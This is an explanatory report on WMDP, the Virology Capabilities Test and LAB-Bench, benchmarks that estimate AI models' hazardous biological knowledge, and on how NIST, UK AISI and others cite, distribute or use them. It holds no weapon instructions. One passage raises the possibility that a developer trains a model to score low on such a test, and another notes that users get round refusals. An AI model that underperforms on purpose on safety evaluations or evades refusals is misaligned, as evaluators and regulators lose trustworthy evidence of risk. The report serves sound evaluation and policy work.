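# Nonprofit Benchmarks of Hazardous Biological Knowledge in Government Guidance and International Reports

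## What are hazardous-knowledge benchmarks, and what can citing one do?

A hazardous-knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks whose score is used as a proxy for an AI model's ability to help someone make a weapon. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge collections of text and can discuss virology or chemistry as fluently as everyday subjects. Developers run these benchmarks on new models and often publish the scores in a system card, a public report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Governments also read the scores because they worry about the same risk.

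Nonprofit organisations built three of the benchmarks mentioned most often. The Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) with university and company partners in March 2024. FutureHouse, which aims to automate scientific research, released LAB-Bench in July 2024. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, led the development of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in April 2025. None of the three organisations is a regulator or a standards body, but their work reaches officials. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), SecureBio's account of its own year, reports that speakers referred to VCT throughout a hearing of the US House Energy and Commerce Committee. Depending on the document and its wording, citing a benchmark may only support a claim, or it may oblige a company to act.

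### Why testers measure a proxy

Governments want to know whether a model's help would let a person make a working biological or chemical weapon that they could not make without it. Nobody can safely test that directly, because someone would have to try to make the weapon, which most countries' laws forbid and which could kill people. A written exam on weapon-making would avoid laboratory work, but its answer key would amount to a manual. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) write in *The WMDP Benchmark* that they left out the most dangerous material because a dataset of it would make attackers more capable. US export controls restrict the release of certain technical information, and Li and colleagues took legal advice on those rules before they published. Governments also classify some of what they know about weapons, so only people with security clearance could write or mark a test of it, and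 outsiders could not check the result.

Testers therefore measure a proxy, which is safe to test and which they take as a sign of something unsafe or illegal to test directly. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels, from least to most hazardous: general biology, expert knowledge that a weapon-maker would need along the way, and instructions for a weapon. WMDP's questions come from the middle level. Each covers a precursor to the dangerous knowledge, a neighbouring topic or a component of it, on the assumption that a model strong at the middle level will tend to be strong at the most hazardous one.

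The builders checked part of that assumption. While writing the biology questions, they set aside 122 as too sensitive to publish, and they later ran a small open model on both the published and the private questions. It scored about the same on both sets. After they removed hazardous knowledge from the model, its scores were lower but still about the same on both. This suggests that scores on the published questions track scores on more sensitive ones, though both sets came from the same writing process. It doesn't show that scores on either set track the ability to make anything.

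WMDP is better for ruling out a danger than for proving one. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into the right sequence of steps. Strong models have not had low scores for some time. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary co-written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, reports that OpenAI's o1 model scores around 87% on WMDP, compared with 60% for human experts.

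Uplift studies test more directly whether AI models help people, by comparing how well people do a task with a model and without one. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners up to 13 hours on the longest biology tasks and found that those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models working alone often did better still, so a benchmark score can overstate what a beginner gets from a model. A score can also understate what a user gets, because a determined user can question a model for hours while VCT covers only single exchanges, as Cai points out in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work.

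All of that happens on a screen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large AI developers set up to work on safety, describes a more physical test in *Latest from the FMF*. Beginners attempt a laboratory procedure at biosafety level 2, the level for moderate-risk material, with one group using an AI model and the other only the internet. Even this is a proxy, since nobody makes a weapon. Mueller and Donoughe, who direct SecureBio and its AI work, still call it an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk.

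### WMDP: a test of knowledge and of forgetting

WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The first release had 4,157, according to the Center for AI Safety's launch post, *The WMDP Benchmark*. Each question has four options, so random guessing earns about 25%. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants first drew up threat models, which describe the stages of an attack, and then wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Two further experts judged whether each biology and chemistry question was sensitive. The team discarded any question that an expert flagged as sensitive.

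The WMDP paper presents its public benchmark as an answer to a need that a government had stated. Its abstract opens with the White House executive order on AI, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, and with the order's concern that language models could help malicious actors develop biological, cyber and chemical weapons. It then says that government institutions and AI companies were already developing tests for this, but that the existing tests were private and covered few kinds of misuse.

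WMDP is meant both to measure hazardous knowledge and to support unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses one body of knowledge and keeps the rest. The usual safeguard trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can sometimes get around the refusals. A model that no longer has the knowledge can't reveal it, though someone with a copy of the model might teach it again. The builders' method works on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. It pushes those numbers away from their original pattern on hazardous text and keeps them close to it on ordinary text.

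WMDP is also used to measure how well unlearning methods work. A good method should bring the WMDP score down towards 25% and leave scores on general tests almost unchanged. With the first version of the WMDP builders' method, an open model called Zephyr-7B fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model lost more knowledge in areas close to the hazardous material, including much of its introductory virology. Because WMDP has this second purpose, an official who sees a low score would want to know whether the model never learned the material or whether its developer trained it to do badly on this kind of question.

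### VCT: troubleshooting virology experiments

VCT comes closer to testing practical skill than benchmarks of book knowledge do. Its questions describe a situation in a virology laboratory and ask what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research (the average was almost six), and 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. AI Frontiers gives the number of virologists as 57. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions double-blind, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

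SecureBio also left out a small portion of virology that it judged too hazardous. The test covers standard techniques that researchers use every day for good ends, and SecureBio says the test does not measure hazardousness as such. The link to weapons rests on the inference that a model that can troubleshoot an ordinary virology experiment could probably help troubleshoot a malicious one.

The answer format makes VCT much harder to guess than WMDP. Zhang and colleagues explain that each question comes with 4 to 10 statements and that the model has to identify all the true ones. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right about one time in 16, and a ten-statement question about one time in 1,000. This is one reason VCT scores look low beside WMDP scores and why the two should not be compared. Human experts answered in the same format, with 15 to 30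 minutes a question and access to anything except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole benchmark.

The best-known result from VCT is that o3 "outperformed 94% of virologists", which SecureBio calculated by comparing the model with one virologist at a time.

1. Each virologist declares the areas of virology that they know best.
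2. SecureBio gives that virologist a set of questions from those areas, leaving out any that the virologist helped to write or review.
3. The virologist answers, and the share of correct answers is the virologist's score.
4. SecureBio works out the model's score on exactly the same questions.
5. If the model's score is higher, the model has outperformed that virologist.
6. After doing this for everyone, SecureBio reports the percentage of virologists whom the model outperformed.

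Suppose a virologist gets 5 of 20 questions right and the model gets 9 of the same 20. The model wins that comparison, 45% to 25%. If it won 94 of 100 such comparisons, the headline figure would be 94%.

The figure is therefore a rank among people, and the model still got more than half of the questions wrong. Testing experts in their own specialities is fairer to them than a general virology exam would be, but it still compares the model with individuals working alone, whereas scientists with a failed experiment usually ask a colleague. *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) describes a grant that the funder Open Philanthropy recommended in March 2025 to find out how a group of experts does on VCT. The result also depends on the answer key, in which a "correct" answer is one that a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio reads the result as a sign that leading models are surprisingly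 good at finding the expert consensus and that single experts are worse at it than the builders had expected. The two builders' accounts differ slightly on the rank, with AI Frontiers putting o3 in the 95th percentile.

SecureBio has several sets of virology questions with different baselines, so a VCT score means little unless the reader knows which set produced it. For its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used 350 unpublished troubleshooting questions, on which the average human score was 40%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers only VCT's 101 text-only questions.

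The Frontier Model Forum, whose AI Safety Fund supported the work, describes the dataset as available to safety teams, regulatory bodies and academic researchers working on AI and biological safety. Others cannot easily see the questions and have to rely on the scores those groups publish.

### LAB-Bench and its ProtocolQA questions

FutureHouse built LAB-Bench to measure progress towards AI that can do research. *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024), FutureHouse's announcement, describes 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories, which include searching the scientific literature, reading figures, retrieving information from databases and handling DNA sequences. Rodriques treats human-level performance as necessary but not sufficient for an AI system to be a valuable scientific assistant, so on this view a high score is a good sign. Evaluators concerned about weapons have used the same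 questions and treated a high score as a warning.

They have shown most interest in ProtocolQA. A protocol is a set of written instructions for a laboratory procedure. To make a question, the writer changes or removes a step in a published protocol, describes the poor result that would follow, and asks how to correct the procedure. The protocols are common, so ProtocolQA is a looser proxy for weapons skill than VCT. Using it in biosecurity assumes that skill at finding mistakes in harmless procedures carries over to harmful ones.

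The human baseline on ProtocolQA depends heavily on the format. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses an expert score of 79% for the multiple-choice version, and AI Frontiers gives the same figure, with o3 at 78%. For its gpt-oss model card, OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions so that respondents had to supply the correction without answer choices, and tested 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42% and their consensus score 54%, and every model in OpenAI's comparison scored below both. In 2025, an official's statement that AI models had roughly caught up with experts on ProtocolQA would therefore have been correct only for the multiple-choice version.

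Rodriques warned at the outset that a model can do better than chance on multiple-choice questions by eliminating unlikely options, without knowing how to work out the answer. Use of the benchmark has spread nonetheless. Its harder successor, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), calls it a "de facto benchmark" for AI's scientific research capabilities. The phrase resembles "de facto standard", which means a measure that is widely used although no recognised body has adopted it.

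| | WMDP | VCT | LAB-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Center for AI Safety with partners, including SecureBio and Scale AI | SecureBio, with the Center for AI Safety | FutureHouse |
| Date | March 2024 | April 2025 | July 2024 |
| Size | 3,668 questions | 322 questions | 2,457 questions |
| Access | Public, apart from 122 biology questions that the builders removed | Restricted to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers | 80% public, 20% private |
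| Human baseline | 60% (experts) | 22.1% (virologists, in their own specialities) | Varies by category; 79% on multiple-choice ProtocolQA |
| Purpose | Measure hazardous knowledge and test methods of removing it | Measure practical help with virology experiments | Measure ability to do biology research |

WMDP is the only one of the three benchmarks that anyone can download in full. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall answers instead of working them out. FutureHouse keeps a fifth of LAB-Bench private to check for this. People can find published answers too, and a few participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues came across LAB-Bench questions online. VCT is better protected against such leaks, but fewer people can check it for bad questions.

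### The official bodies and their documents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US federal agency for measurement and standards. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact point with companies for testing AI models. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Under that name, it drafted guidelines for developers, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), and released a second draft for public comment in January 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government research body that tests models and publishes software for doing so.

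The International AI Safety Report is a review of the evidence by independent experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 countries. In the European Union, the AI Act is binding law, and providers of general-purpose AI models can use a voluntary 2025 Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's AI Office oversees those providers. Legislators elsewhere address AI through bills, statutes and hearings.

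Some of these bodies also pay the people who build the benchmarks. Mueller and Donoughe say SecureBio's work in 2025 included a research contract with CAISI and a role in a contract to deliver biological evaluations for the EU AI Office. These contracts make SecureBio a supplier but do not make any of its tests part of a rule.

### Four uses of a benchmark in an official document

The weakest use of a benchmark is as evidence for a claim, as in this invented example: "Recent models outscore most virologists on VCT, which suggests that expert help is becoming easier to obtain." This sentence does not require a developer to run VCT or report a score, and it may not cover the developer's model. Its effect is indirect, since it may persuade a minister that the risk deserves a law. For the minister, the words to examine are "which suggests", because they mark the whole inference from test scores,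 which are a proxy, to the danger.

An official document can also offer a benchmark as an example of a method, as in this invented sentence: "Developers should assess the risk of biological misuse, for instance with a benchmark such as WMDP." The recommendation is to assess the risk, and the developer may choose another test. Naming WMDP still favors it somewhat, because a company that picks a different test may have to defend the choice. How much weight the recommendation carries depends on the document. NIST (2025) issued its misuse guidelines as a draft and invited comments until 15 March 2025, so a developer could ignore them without breaking any rule.

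An official body can also run or distribute a benchmark itself. Its report might say, "The Institute ran VCT on the model before its release and gave the developer the results." The developer then has a government score on a test it did not choose, and good reason to run the same test in advance. Distribution has a milder effect. UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, has a public collection of ready-made tests, Inspect Evals, whose pages for *WMDP* and *LAB-Bench* give the commands for running each benchmark on a model. Developers don't have to use these tests, but those who do get the questions, prompts and scoring rules in the form the collection provides, which makes their results easier to compare with those of others who use it.

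The strongest use of a benchmark is as a legal requirement. A hypothetical rule might read, "A provider shall report its model's VCT score before release and shall apply additional safeguards if the model outperforms the median expert." A developer who skipped the test would break the law, and one whose model scored high would have to pay for additional safeguards. Details that a reader of an expert report could ignore would become grounds for dispute, such as which version of VCT counts, who qualifies as an expert, and whether a small company can obtain the restricted questions. The threshold would also need to be chosen carefully. By SecureBio's account, the first model to beat the median virologist came out in February 2024, more than a year before VCT itself, so the safeguard requirement would have applied to leading models from the day the rule took effect.

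A formal reference point is a measure named in a law, code, standard or official guideline so that using it, or scoring on it, affects compliance. A requirement is the clearest case. But if following a voluntary code counts as a way of complying with a statute, a benchmark that the code offers as an accepted method can matter a great deal, even if the code names it only as an example. A "shall" in a draft is not binding, so a benchmark's force depends on both the wording and the legal status of the document. An official can use a benchmark in any of the four ways even if no standards body has reviewed it.

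Companies can also commit to using a benchmark. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's safety framework, which names VCT and WMDP among the benchmarks the company uses. On its own, this is a promise that xAI can revise. A statute requiring developers to follow their published frameworks would give the promise legal weight, even if the statute named no benchmarks.

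## Which benchmarks does US government guidance cite?

NIST's draft guidelines on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, have cited two of the three nonprofit benchmarks but do not require anyone to use either. The guidelines advise companies on how to stop people from deliberately using powerful AI models to cause harm. The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, wrote both public drafts. The July 2024 draft cites WMDP once, and the January 2025 draft instead cites LAB-Bench twice, all in endnotes. Neither draft mentions VCT, which SecureBio released three months after the January draft.

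| Benchmark | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | One endnote, among examples of cheap screening tests | No citation |
| LAB-Bench | No citation | Two endnotes: one gives examples of public question-and-answer tests, the other concerns the writing of multiple-choice questions |
| VCT | No citation | No citation |

### WMDP as a cheap first test

NIST cites the WMDP paper in its advice on reducing the cost of testing. It would like developers to measure a dangerous capability directly, or to use another measurement from which they can reliably infer it. Because the most accurate test may be expensive, NIST lets developers start with cheaper ones, such as automated tests on tasks that are easier than the dangerous one. A model that fails an easy task probably can't do a hard one. If the model passes, or the result is unclear, the developer should use more expensive,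 precise tests. The endnote lists three works: the WMDP paper, a set of hacking challenges from New York University, and a framework from the University of California, Berkeley, called *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often*.

This fits the WMDP builders' view of what their test can show. It also means WMDP saves money only on models that score low, since the developer of a leading model has to pay for the expensive tests anyway.

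In January 2025, NIST kept its advice to start with cheap tests but reworded it and dropped the endnote citing WMDP. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST's announcement listing the main changes, does not mention WMDP. NIST may have dropped the citation simply because it was rewriting the sentence. A new appendix to the January draft shows that NIST had also become more doubtful about easy tests in biology, which may have contributed.

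Neither draft cites WMDP for its other purpose, unlearning. NIST lists reducing a model's harmful knowledge as a possible safeguard in both drafts, but cites other research on how to do this.

### LAB-Bench as an example and as a lesson

The January draft has a new appendix on ways to measure misuse risk. In the simplest method, a tester gives the model fixed questions and scores its answers. NIST's examples are MMLU (a broad academic test), GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) and "other widely used, public benchmarks". NIST cites LAB-Bench only in the endnote, alongside MMLU and GPQA, as an example of this format. It does not claim that a LAB-Bench score measures weapons risk.

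The other citation is in an appendix on chemical and biological misuse. NIST advises test-writers to include plausible wrong answers, so that a model can't reach the right one by elimination, and cites the LAB-Bench paper on this point. It also suggests trying some questions without answer choices to see whether the format affects the results. Human scores on the two versions of ProtocolQA suggest that the effect can be large.

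NIST does not name any biology benchmarks in this appendix. It says that automated benchmarks typically have hundreds or thousands of questions, covering a broad range of topics with both beneficial and harmful uses. In the appendix on cyber misuse, by contrast, it cites two sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and the New York University set, as examples of a widely used kind of test.

### What the citations commit anyone to

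Both drafts carry the same disclaimer. NIST writes that identifying a product "does not imply recommendation or endorsement of any product or service", and that the product may not be the best available. The disclaimer refers to equipment, software and materials that NIST identifies to describe an "experimental procedure". It reads like a standard notice for laboratory papers, and the guidelines describe no NIST experiment. Even so, FutureHouse could not fairly advertise LAB-Bench as approved by NIST, and a developer could not defend a weak testing programme by pointing to the endnote.

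The guidelines are voluntary, and NIST presents its recommended practices as examples. A company that prefers another practice can document why it works at least as well, which puts mild pressure on companies to follow the recommendations or explain themselves. But NIST recommends evaluating a model's dangerous capabilities before release without tying this to any benchmark, so a company that writes its own questions doesn't need to explain why it didn't use LAB-Bench.

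The guidelines also remained a draft after January 2025. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), a news post updated in March 2026, describes the draft guide as still an active initiative in August 2025.

### How closely a test resembles the danger

NIST doesn't provide a list of approved benchmarks, but it does provide a way to judge them. In the January draft, NIST sorts tests by how the task in the test relates to the misuse that the tester fears. It describes five relations, which run roughly from the most direct to the least:

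- A close match is essentially the task that an attacker would carry out. In computer security, an authorised attempt to break into a real system would qualify.
- A safe proxy is a version of the dangerous task that is less risky to carry out but needs the same abilities. An example is making a harmless agent that poses similar technical problems to a dangerous one.
- A subtask is one step in the misuse. A model that does badly at a necessary step will probably not manage the whole.
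- A task that requires similar capabilities need not be part of the misuse, but experts think it draws on similar skills. The weaker the similarity, the more error anyone using the result has to accept.
- A simpler task is one that experts are fairly confident is much easier than the misuse, even if they are unsure exactly how the two are related. If a model fails it, the model probably poses no significant risk.

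NIST does not assign WMDP, VCT or LAB-Bench to these categories in the January draft. WMDP fairly clearly belongs with simpler tasks, because the July 2024 endnote cites it in connection with them. VCT seems to belong with tasks that require similar capabilities, since it tests troubleshooting in ordinary virology. ProtocolQA could also go there, although it is less similar because it covers common laboratory procedures. Much of the rest of LAB-Bench, such as reading figures and searching databases, looks more like a simpler task.

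Failing a simpler task is evidence that a model is safe, but passing one is not evidence that it is dangerous, because the actual misuse may be far harder. NIST's scheme therefore does not support citing a high WMDP score as proof that a model could help build a weapon.

For chemical and biological risks, NIST regards close matches and safe proxies as the most direct measurements, but they can require specialised laboratories and raise their own safety problems. It treats subtasks and tasks requiring similar capabilities as second best. It warns that simpler tasks often have limited use because leading models often match human experts on them, but makes an exception for some work, especially the design of agents and testing by computer simulation.

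This warning undercuts the use for which NIST had cited WMDP six months earlier. A simple test can still rule out concern about a small or old model with little effort, but not about a leading model that already does as well as the experts.

### The joint US-UK tests

Part of NIST's evidence for that warning came from the government's own testing. In late 2024, the US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In the January draft, NIST cites its reports on both tests, along with OpenAI's system card for o1, to show that leading models often match experts on simpler tasks.

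NIST also draws a lesson about evaluation from the joint tests, in which models did better on tasks involving DNA and protein sequences when they could run Python code and use bioinformatics software. Testing a model without these tools may therefore understate what a user with ordinary scientific software could get from it. The guidelines don't name the question sets behind this finding.

NIST suggests testing models with the tools that human experts use, including literature search, and reporting which tools were available. It also recommends that developers try to get the best performance from the model, for instance by adjusting the prompts or training it further. Two published scores on the same benchmark may therefore differ because one tester did more of this than the other. Users may still find better methods after release, so developers may want to forecast how much those could improve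 performance.

### Benchmarks beside other kinds of evaluation

NIST describes benchmarks as one of four common kinds of chemical and biological evaluation. Their advantage is speed, because a developer can put thousands of questions to a model and score the answers automatically. In an assistant task evaluation, the model must give usable guidance on a specific task, such as writing out a full laboratory procedure, and graders mark the answer against a rubric. In an expert assessment, specialists judge the model's answers or question it freely, sometimes acting as attackers.

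The remaining kind is the uplift study. Some involve only computer tasks, others have participants plan an entire operation without physically carrying out any of it, and the most demanding take place in a laboratory. NIST considers uplift studies generally more reliable than expert assessment as evidence of real-world capability, because they measure what people accomplish. Laboratory studies provide the most complete evidence but cost the most.

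Uplift studies can also show how much results vary among a model's users, which a benchmark can't do because it tests the model alone. NIST advises researchers to look closely at the participants who do best, because a few outliers may pose a serious risk even if the average participant improves only a little.

NIST advises connecting the cheap tests to the expensive ones. For example, a developer could run a laboratory study every year to find out which skills made the difference, then write a benchmark to test those skills. WMDP was instead based on threat models, and FutureHouse based LAB-Bench on the everyday work of research biologists.

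NIST also suggests that a developer explain what each result implies about misuse, including which of the five relations applies and why the difficulty is appropriate. When a model is compared with human experts, it would be useful to know who the experts were and how much time they had. SecureBio reports much of this information for VCT. VCT's image questions also fit NIST's advice, since NIST expects image analysis to be useful for laboratory troubleshooting.

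When evaluations of the same model give conflicting results, NIST advises developers to err on the side of caution, because missing a dangerous capability could cause serious harm. For example, if a model does poorly on a multiple-choice test but gives detailed and accurate answers when virologists question it, a developer following this advice would not use the low score to dismiss the virologists' findings.

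### Comparing a new model with one already studied

Few developers can afford a laboratory study for every model. As a cheaper option, NIST suggests comparing the new model with a "proxy model", an older model whose risks researchers understand better. In NIST's example, laboratory studies have found that the older model gives people "sufficient uplift" in making a virus. The new model does significantly worse on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, so its developer might conclude that the risk is manageable.

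The comparison in the example does not establish whether the new model is dangerously helpful. Suppose the older model, A, which is known to help, scores 45% on a troubleshooting benchmark and the new model, B, scores 20%. B is clearly weaker than A, but nobody knows the score at which a model starts to be dangerously helpful. If that score is 40%, B is well below it, but if it is 15%, B has already passed it.

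The developer needs a third model, C, which a laboratory study has found to give people little or no help. Suppose C scores 30%.

- If B scores 20%, it is weaker than a model that gave little help, and the developer has reasonable evidence that the risk is low.
- If B scores 38%, it lies between the harmless model and the helpful one, and the comparison settles nothing.
- If B scores 50%, it has beaten the model known to help, and the developer should test B directly.

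The number of questions also affects whether a gap between two models' scores is meaningful. On a test as long as VCT (322 questions), the difference between scores of 20% and 30% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, if the two models' results are treated as independent. A ten-point gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but a five-point gap could easily be.

For this purpose, a benchmark only has to rank models by their real usefulness to an attacker, not measure danger on an absolute scale. It can still rank them wrongly. If B's developer had trained it on published WMDP questions, B would look more capable than it is. If the developer had used unlearning, B might score very low on WMDP and still be able to help with laboratory problems that WMDP doesn't cover. NIST recommends keeping test questions out of the training data and measuring any overlap.

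One benchmark would probably not be enough to show that two models are similar. In the July 2024 draft, NIST accepted the older model's results as a guide to the new one's risk if the two were similar "across a broad range of evaluations". If the comparison was inconclusive or pointed to a significant risk, the developer was to evaluate the new model separately. The method also requires existing laboratory studies of the older models.

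### What commenters asked for

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the July 2024 draft, according to NIST. In comments, Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in Oxford, asked NIST to recommend that developers validate both their evaluations and their estimates of risk.

Schuett and colleagues also wanted guidance on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs particular safeguards. They suggested that the guidelines might also use these thresholds to help define which models they cover, though perhaps only in a later version. Thresholds could give a benchmark much more influence than a citation in an endnote does. To apply a threshold consistently, NIST would need an agreed way to measure the capability, and a benchmark with a pass mark would be an obvious candidate.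 The January 2025 draft doesn't set a pass mark.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a submission on the January draft, repeats an earlier warning that developers might feel pressure to prove in a laboratory that their tests had uncovered a real danger. That could lead to more of the risky experiments that biosecurity policy is meant to control. NIST had observed that organisations typically find safe proxies more valuable than close matches when dangerous agents are involved. The center wanted NIST to go further and recommend that developers not run close-match tests on dangerous, transmissible agents at all.

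This objection limits how fully anyone can meet GovAI's request. The most convincing way to validate a biological benchmark would be to test whether high-scoring models help people make something dangerous, and nobody should run that experiment. A developer can check the benchmark against work with harmless agents, but must then assume that the result carries over to dangerous ones.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also thought that NIST was paying too much attention to chatbots. Some AI models learn from biological data, such as protein sequences, and can propose new biological designs. The center's submission on the July 2024 draft, *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, asked NIST to cover the largest of these explicitly. An expert may be unable to tell whether a proposed sequence is dangerous by looking at it, so a question set with an answer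 key is a poor way to test such a model. In 2025 the center added that developers should test whether a general-purpose model can help people misuse these specialised ones. A high score on WMDP or VCT would not show whether a model can do this, because both benchmarks ask questions rather than having the model operate a biological design tool.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit, was more concerned with who designs the tests. It asked NIST to encourage developers to consult independent experts when designing capability evaluations, because their own employees have a strong interest in the outcome. Nonprofit benchmarks partly provide this independence, since people outside the AI company write the questions, but much of it is lost if the company chooses which benchmarks to run and which scores to publish. CDT also wanted developers to give independent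 evaluators access to models before release.

SIIA, a software trade association, urged NIST to recognise that the measurement of misuse risk was still limited. It also wanted recommended practices to be labelled "aspirational" where NIST could not yet offer technical guidance.

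## How do the UK AI Security Institute and institutes elsewhere use them?

NIST does no more than cite nonprofit benchmarks. UK AISI has helped distribute WMDP and LAB-Bench in Inspect Evals and has worked with SecureBio to build a new biology benchmark, but its main public report on AI capabilities relies on private tests for chemistry and biology. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has compared models with human experts on part of LAB-Bench.

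### WMDP and LAB-Bench in Inspect Evals

UK AISI released its Inspect testing software to the public in May 2024 and announced the Inspect Evals collection that November. UK AISI reported that Inspect had more than 50 contributors by then, including other AI safety institutes, leading AI companies and major safety research organisations. Many of the people who test models for governments and companies can therefore run anything in the collection with little extra work.

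The Inspect Evals catalogue includes WMDP and LAB-Bench but no test of virology troubleshooting. VCT, which tests this, would be hard to include because anyone can install the collection and read the questions. The catalogue lists WMDP and LAB-Bench under "Safeguards", along with tests of whether attackers can hijack an AI agent or get a model to break its rules. This is an odd category for LAB-Bench, which tests useful research skills, especially since ChemBench, a set of 2,786 chemistry questions, is under "Knowledge". Whoever categorised LAB-Bench seems to have had biosecurity in mind.

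UK AISI created the collection with Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, but no longer runs it. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the page for the software's 23 November 2026 release, lists Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, as the maintainer. It describes the software as a beta version and still lists UK AISI as the author, so a company that installs it could easily mistake it for a government product.

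Volunteers have done much of the work of adapting published benchmarks to Inspect. A project manager and another contributor review their plans and code. Generality Labs now accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Anyone else can report a fault and upload the records of the test run that show it.

These checks help ensure that the software runs a benchmark properly. They don't establish that WMDP is a good proxy for the ability to help with a weapon, and UK AISI's own researchers have helped document weaknesses in WMDP. The collection also includes school mathematics problems, questions about Ugandan culture and a test of skill with a text editor, so a benchmark's inclusion doesn't show that it measures a danger. The maintainers don't vouch for the code of some entries. They list LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench by Laurent and colleagues, only "for discoverability",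 and tell users to review the outside code before running it.

How a benchmark is distributed still affects how people measure a model. The Inspect Evals version of LAB-Bench, the benchmark Rodriques announced, has 1,967 questions, the public 80% of the original. Of these, 600 cover DNA and protein sequences, 520 cover database searches, and only 108 come from ProtocolQA, the part of most interest to biosecurity evaluators. An overall score would therefore be a poor measure of skill with laboratory procedures, but users can run each of the eight parts separately.

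The software also reports three scores for LAB-Bench, because a model may answer that it has insufficient information. For example, a model might attempt 80 of 100 questions and get 60 right.

- Its accuracy is 60%, the share of all questions that it got right.
- Its precision is 75%, the share of attempted questions that it got right.
- Its coverage is 80%, the share of questions that it attempted.

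A developer could truthfully report either 60% or 75% as the model's score. For database and sequence questions, Inspect Evals gives one average for each category, whereas FutureHouse reported results for smaller groups of tasks. For WMDP, Inspect Evals calculates only accuracy, with separate tests for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A rule that required "a LAB-Bench score" would have to specify the version, the part and the scoring method, and many developers would probably use the software's defaults.

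### Private tests in the Frontier AI Trends Report

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on two years of testing more than 30 leading AI systems. Its chapter on chemistry and biology doesn't name WMDP, VCT or LAB-Bench. UK AISI did use outside benchmarks elsewhere in the report. It used SWE-bench for software engineering and compared models' safeguards with their scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. For chemistry and biology, it used two "privately developed" sets of more than 280 questions each, along with longer tasks. The report doesn't identify the question writers, so outside contractors may have contributed.

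The questions are open-ended and cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge of the two subjects. Some are about troubleshooting. UK AISI also tested models on problems that a beginner might photograph in a laboratory and ask about.

| UK AISI's private test | Human expert score | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Up to 60% above the experts' score |
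| Chemistry questions | 48% | Catching up quickly |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | Almost 90% above the experts' score |
| Chemistry troubleshooting | 38% | Above the experts |
| Three troubleshooting tasks with images | 42%, 48% and 64% | Above the experts for the first time in mid-2025 |

The percentages in the last column are relative to the experts' scores, which makes them easy to misread. A minister who hears that AI is "90% better than experts" might imagine a nearly perfect model and experts who know very little. In biology troubleshooting, experts score 44%, so a model that does "almost 90%" better scores a little over 80%. Where experts score 38%, a model that does 60% better scores about 61%.

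The result also depends on who counts as an expert. UK AISI used people with PhDs in relevant subjects or "equivalent professionals", giving the example of someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Such a person may know a lot about biological weapons but little about why a laboratory procedure failed. SecureBio applied a stricter standard of expertise in its baseline for VCT by testing virologists in their own specialities.

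Still, UK AISI's private tests support SecureBio's main finding that models can outperform experts. UK AISI first saw a model beat its experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model it tested could do so. By SecureBio's account, the first model to beat the median virologist on VCT came out in February 2024. The two tests used different question formats and different experts, but the dates are only a few months apart. This makes it less likely that the VCT result is due to a quirk of its questions, though both tests measure only advice given on a screen.

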